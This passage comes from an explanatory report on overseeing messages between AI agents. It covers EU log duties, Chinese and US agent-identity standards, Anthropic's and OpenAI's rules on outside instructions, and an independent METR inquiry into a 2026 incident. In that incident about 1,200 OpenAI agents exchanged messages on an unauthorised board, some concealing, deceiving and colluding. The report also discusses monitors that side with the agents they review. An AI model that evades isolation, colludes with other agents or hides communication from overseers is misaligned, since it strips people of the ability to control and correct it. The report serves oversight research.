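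Requiring a person to approve every message would not solve this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, compares the problem to a known attack on login systems. The attacker sends approval requests to someone's phone until they tap "allow" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can train its user to do the same.

### Who may demand the log

A national regulator can demand the logs from the developer if it gives reasons, and the operator must cooperate with the authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also gave the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. A large company that breaches its log or oversight duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

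The candidate has weaker rights. She can ask the firm to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects her, but the Act doesn't entitle her to the log. Data protection law gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, which could include the message about her pregnancy if the firm still has it. The Act doesn't give the recruitment agency or a journalist any right to see the haulage firm's log.

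A log at the firm's own endpoint would satisfy these rules, so the agents can keep their end-to-end encryption. Sealing the hiring agent in an enclave that kept no log would break them. The Act therefore allows a channel that excludes outside observers if regulators can still get the records of the high-risk systems in it.

### China's identity codes

The EU's duties start with what a system is used for, whereas China has begun with the agent's identity. In June 2026 China's standards administration announced seven documents on connecting agents, together called GB/Z 185-2026. More than 70 companies helped write them, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026).

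An operator registers its agent with an approved service, which verifies the agent, opens an account, assigns the agent a unique code and issues credentials. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The service can later suspend, restore or revoke an agent's identity.

If the haulage firm and the recruitment agency were in China and followed these documents, each would know which registered agent it was dealing with. An investigator could trace the code to the account behind it. Like any credential, the code would not show that the agent had composed a particular message. It is also unclear how the one-code-per-agent rule applies when an operator starts 50 copies of an agent for an afternoon and then deletes them.

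The ministry's explanation covers registration, discovery, messaging and tool use, but not how long anyone must keep the messages. An investigator could therefore identify both agents and still find no record of what they wrote.

The documents are guidance for now. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* that the administration plans to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. Standards for auditing agents should follow, though it is unclear whether they will be mandatory.

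China is also preparing a binding security standard for agents. On 27 June, the Standardization Administration of China (2026) ordered work on basic security requirements for agent applications, as one of 29 compulsory standards that mostly cover products such as farm equipment and electric wheelchairs. The drafters, who include China Mobile and the national computer emergency response centre, have until the end of 2027 to finish it.

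### American work on agent identity

The US work is voluntary and at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a NIST project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft covers ways to tell agents from people, link an agent to the user who delegated a task, and log what the agent did. Its questions include how to make these logs tamper-proof and trace each action back to a human authorisation.

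The haulage firm could use this project to control its own agent, but not to do much about the agency's agent. Booth and colleagues focus on agents inside a company, where the company has more control, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. Most of the difficult cases in channels between companies involve these external agents.

The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's August post, which drew on those responses, warns against people sharing their passwords with agents, a practice that is already common. When an agent logs in this way, the website may be unable to distinguish it from its user. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

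Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the US government also had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Identifiers, logs and the objections to them

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues had already proposed combining identifiers with activity logs. An identifier would show the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and could include details about the system and the people responsible for it. The log would record the agent's inputs and actions. They also propose real-time monitoring, because a log may reveal a problem only after the damage is done.

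These measures work best together, because an investigator looking into a discriminatory message may need the identifier to trace it to the haulage firm and the log to find out what led to it.

Chan and colleagues describe versions of identifiers and logs that differ in how much they reveal and how intrusive they are. An identifier might disclose only that an agent is present, or it might name the user. A log might record only the times when the agent used its tools, or every word it read and wrote.

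Privacy is the more immediate objection. If a personal assistant shows the same identifier to an addiction clinic, a trade union and a recruitment site, anyone who can combine their records can learn a great deal about its user, even if the user never posted anything in public. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that privacy came up repeatedly at an IETF meeting in San Francisco, and asks what it means for the people the agents represent.

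Agents could reduce this risk by using a different identifier for each service. The company that issued the identifiers would keep the link to the user and disclose it only in response to a lawful request. That would stop the clinic and the recruitment site from matching their records on the user, but the issuer could still connect all the identifiers to that person, and someone could steal its records.

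The objection about concentrated power also arises from the issuer's position. If most websites admitted only registered agents, whoever ran the register could decide who takes part in a large share of online business. Revocation under the Chinese scheme is clearly useful against an agent that commits fraud, but it could also silence an agent that helps people organise a protest.

Private companies could gain similar power without any law. Large providers can afford registration, monitoring and storage, but a person running an open model at home may not be able to. If websites turned away unregistered agents, that person might have to switch to a large provider, which would then hold the logs as well.

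The case for identifiers is strongest where an agent can seriously harm a particular person, as in hiring or payments, and much weaker for a forum where agents exchange poems. Requiring identifiers everywhere would mean collecting far more information about ordinary people than investigators are likely to need.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic published its new constitution in January 2026. Fortune (2026) highlighted its discussion of whether Claude has any well-being. Anthropic can use the constitution to create and grade training data, so it can shape the model without appearing in every conversation. It applies to the company's mainline production models, but not necessarily to models for research or internal use.

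Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, who are Anthropic, the operator and the user. It should treat instructions from anyone else in a conversation as information. If the haulage firm's hiring agent runs on Claude, the agency's agent is not one of its principals. Claude should be courteous to the agency's agent, but if the agent writes "raise your offer to 52,000 euros", Claude learns what the agency wants and has no duty to comply.

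Anthropic asks Claude to judge messages between agents by whether its human principals would approve of them if they fully understood them. A message meant to evade human oversight fails this test. Claude should not act on such a message or pass it on, and should tell a responsible person when it can.

The test allows some secrets. The haulage firm would be happy for its agent to hide the highest salary it would pay from the agency, just as it would expect a human recruiter to. But it would not approve if the two agents agreed to settle at 50,000 euros and report that no better deal was possible.

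The words "if they fully understood it" matter most for slang like that in Emergence World. A Claude agent might write a message that nobody at the firm can follow, judge that people there would approve of its meaning, and send it. The message would pass the test, but the firm would have a log it can't read. So the test needs a separate requirement that people can understand the messages. The EU's oversight rules may supply that requirement for a hiring agent.

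The test also depends on the principals being honest. Suppose two rival haulage firms secretly agree to keep accountants' pay below 50,000 euros, and tell their agents to coordinate. Both firms' managers understand the messages and approve of them. Job applicants and the competition authority would object, but they are not Claude's principals. Claude would have to refuse on other grounds, such as the constitution's concern for people outside the conversation.

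OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to the constitution, also covers instructions from outsiders. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Text that reaches the model through a tool, file or web page has no authority by default, so the model can use an outside agent's message that arrives this way as information but isn't bound by any instructions in it.

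The two companies largely agree on this point, and their rules give some protection against the hidden instructions found on Moltbook. But rules about whom an agent should obey don't cover what it may write, so two agents could ignore each other's orders and still mislead the people they work for. Anthropic's test covers that case because it applies to the message.

### Whether the training carries over

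A written rule affects Claude's behaviour only if training makes the model follow it in situations the training didn't include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero in tests where it faced fictional dilemmas itself.

Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful because it improved the model's test score but not its results in separate audits.

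One plausible explanation is that a model trained on the test's own cases learns what to do in those cases, while a model that has to advise someone else also learns the reasons. This suggests that Anthropic should teach Claude why overseers need access, as well as showing it hundreds of examples of agents turning down a secret channel. With the examples alone, Claude might refuse an encrypted chat but fail to see that a shared calendar can serve the same purpose. Training on the reasons might carry over better to such cases.

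The result is encouraging but narrow, because a test of fictional dilemmas differs from a week of negotiations in which another agent gradually proposes shortcuts. Jack Lindsey (2026) was gloomier about alignment training in general in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* in December, writing that it "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

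The two findings are compatible, since some methods can carry over well even if most don't. But Lindsey's assessment gives overseers good reason not to treat the constitution as evidence of what Claude will write in an unfamiliar channel. A direct test would put Claude agents in long group tasks, have another agent propose hiding something from the operators, and count how often Claude refuses and reports the proposal. The proposals would have to take forms absent from Claude's training.

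### One trained model among several

Even if the training worked perfectly, it would affect only the agents that run on Claude. If one of ten agents in a channel ran on Claude, it could refuse to join a harmful plan and warn its overseer, but it could not make the other nine write clearly or keep logs.

One honest Claude agent in a group of ten can still help overseers a lot, because the other nine can't keep a plan secret if the tenth reports it. But the nine could move to a group without the Claude agent, just as they could to avoid an auditor, and an overseer who relied on that agent's reports would hear nothing about the new group.

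Operators can make the same choice in advance. The two haulage firms with the secret pay agreement would have reason to avoid a model that might refuse or report them, and could use an open model they had trained to obey. Good behaviour in channels that include Claude is therefore weak evidence about the channels that its operators or other agents kept it out of.

A Claude agent also needs someone to report to, and the person it can reach is usually its own operator. That helps when the agency's agent proposes something improper, but not when the operator is part of the scheme. If the haulage firms switched to another model, they would still have to keep logs of their hiring agents, but a regulator would first need a reason to ask for them.

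## An outside inquiry into agents' messages: OpenAI, summer 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. The episode became known as the Hugging Face incident, after another AI company it affected. OpenAI ran the agents, the models and the computers, so its staff could read nearly everything on the board, while outsiders had to ask the company to see it.

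OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. They had not seen that account beforehand, and checking it was not part of their job.

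### The terms of the inquiry

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI added the last question. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the final week. Earlier episodes during training were out of scope, as were later events, OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies.

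The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They received the messages from the main board and eventually about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators also questioned nine of its researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model any more either.

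METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from redactions that the report points out.

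METR also wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders after serious incidents. The investigators acknowledge in the report that this affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter otherwise.

### Checking the company's selection

On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for terms connected with the incident. On the second visit the investigators tested whether this collection was complete. They picked messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages related to the incident, they traced only three to their writers. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. A larger check indicated that the collection covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

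The investigators wrote in their draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and attributed six more to an agent in the collection.

One untraced message in 100 is a good result, but the true share could be as high as about 4.7 per cent. The board held around 63,000 messages besides the files, so nearly 3,000 could have come from agents whose transcripts the investigators never saw. Many transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The report estimates that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the board's activity overall.

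The investigators could make this check because they had the whole board to compare with the transcripts. They could also publish that the collection was incomplete, which gave OpenAI a reason to supply more. If the agents had used an encrypted channel, or one nobody had found, the investigators would have had no list of messages to check against. They did find signs of a small amount of communication outside the board, which the board's records didn't include.

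### Forty-nine days of reading

Suppose a person spends 20 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files:

70,000 × 20 seconds = 1,400,000 seconds ≈ 389 hours ≈ 49 eight-hour days

Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, or about seven seconds per item. Around 6,000 of the items were files, which usually take longer to read than messages.

The transcripts were a much bigger problem, because many ran to several million tokens. Even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts contain 1.3 billion tokens. At 5 tokens a second, the reading speed in the aCAPTCHA calculation, one person would need about 72,000 hours to read them, or 36 years of full-time work. By the third visit, OpenAI let the investigators' models process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the models could process all 1.3 billion tokens once in just over three minutes.

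The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. These agents searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour. They listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages, along with some random ones, and wrote summaries.

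The investigators read many of the board's messages and selected parts of the transcripts themselves. But the agents' analysis alone came to well over a thousand pages, and for three of the twelve searches, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of it.

### A reader related to the agents under study

About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators used to examine the agents' conduct. The investigators had three worries about this.

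The first was ordinary error. An agent preparing an early chart left out a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice. They also found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not explicitly call an agent's plainly deceptive behaviour deceptive, though nothing indicated that this was deliberate.

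The investigators' last worry was deliberate deception. Agents running Sol had knowingly joined other agents in unauthorised activity, and a new copy of Sol that read about this might be more inclined to side with them. The investigators caught no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* emphasised this admission. The slant towards charitable readings is better documented, however, and it could distort a report without any intent to deceive.

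*How good are slop-vestigators?* offers some evidence on how well models do this work. Human researchers had published an inquiry into another board used by OpenAI agents, on an obscure German wiki. The post compares their findings with those of models given the same logs without the original analysis. The best models covered up to 51 per cent of the human findings, and results improved with more time. The data came from the wiki's pages and site records, so the figure may not apply to transcripts.

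OpenAI's models were also less likely than other models to suggest that the agents had been running inside an AI company. This was still true when the researchers altered the data to point to Anthropic, so a wish to protect OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

A model from another company would have avoided the family connection, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid both problems, even if it read the transcripts less well. The investigators could then focus on passages where the two models disagreed.

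### What sampling and human checks can repair

One person can read a random sample of 1,000 messages in under six hours and estimate the share on a given topic to within about three percentage points. The estimate doesn't depend on which messages a model flags as interesting.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare events. If ten messages out of 70,000 contain a crucial agreement, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 13 per cent chance of including any of them. An even chance requires a sample of about 4,700 messages, or 26 hours of reading.

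People who check the passages a model has flagged can catch inventions and distortions but not omissions. To find omissions, they have to read some of what the model rated unimportant. The investigators read some random parts of the transcripts, but these could cover only a tiny fraction of the total.

The transcripts didn't record the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those 20 were accurate to within a few minutes.

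The meaning of the messages is harder to check. As in Emergence World, many made little sense out of context, and nobody had time to read in full the transcripts that contained the context. A person who asks the model for that context is no longer checking its interpretation independently.

### METR's case for root-cause investigations

Before this inquiry began, METR had called for much deeper ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

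In METR's view, investigators should first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They should also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they should look for the cause by trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with it.

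| Access METR considers necessary or helpful | What the 2026 inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the relevant activity, from the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Retraining without some of the data, to see what changes | Outside the agreed questions |

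The last two rows matter because a description of an incident may not show how to prevent the next one. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took requests from one another. If so, closing the board would not remove the tendency. The inquiry's scope didn't allow the investigators to find out whether the training was the cause.

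METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The summer inquiry did this well, giving the public a detailed account within seven weeks of the events, but it left the causes in training unexplained.

Safety-critical industries such as aviation and healthcare offer a model for investigating incidents involving AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to their formal reporting systems, which collect detailed data on accidents and near misses and help investigators find root causes. Reports on AI incidents rely mostly on public information, which, the paper notes, leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning.

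### Access that the company does not control

Some readers thought the terms were too weak. In LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one objected that the investigators couldn't use the model responsible for most of the activity and had to rely on a participating model to read the transcripts. The reader argued that this method would fail if the models really were scheming together. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. One critic proposed that Congress issue subpoenas, which would override METR's confidentiality agreements and reach material OpenAI had not shown the investigators.

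The strongest argument for compulsion comes from METR's admission about drafting. Investigators who depend on an invitation have to consider whether they will get another one, which a legal right of access would make unnecessary. But compulsion could make companies more guarded. OpenAI's researchers answered questions during a busy week and collected data on request, but a company facing penalties might have its lawyers approve every answer.

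Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate requests for information in September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify at a hearing on 30 September. Unlike a subpoena, an invitation is not legally binding.

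Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures to inform regulation. Such an inquiry would cover more than the conduct of one company's agents, including matters such as safeguards missing from OpenAI's agreement with METR. A duty to keep logs, like the EU's for high-risk systems, would help only if investigators also had the right to see the logs.

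### Security and confidentiality

Companies have serious reasons to limit access. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, contain methods that attackers could copy, or name other firms that had no say in the inquiry. Each outside organisation that holds copies also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March, and in May had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. Companies can reduce this risk by having investigators work on their premises, as OpenAI did.

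Wider access for investigators doesn't necessarily mean that the public learns more. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing. In October 2026 it gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

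METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the following month and drew on extensive private data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

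Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors could use a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research. But Anthropic was also the company being assessed, and it decided which evidence the public could see. Readers know that important evidence is missing and have to trust METR's judgement of it. A regulator could have its own reviewers read the redacted passages on Anthropic's premises and rule on whether the company had good reason to withhold them.
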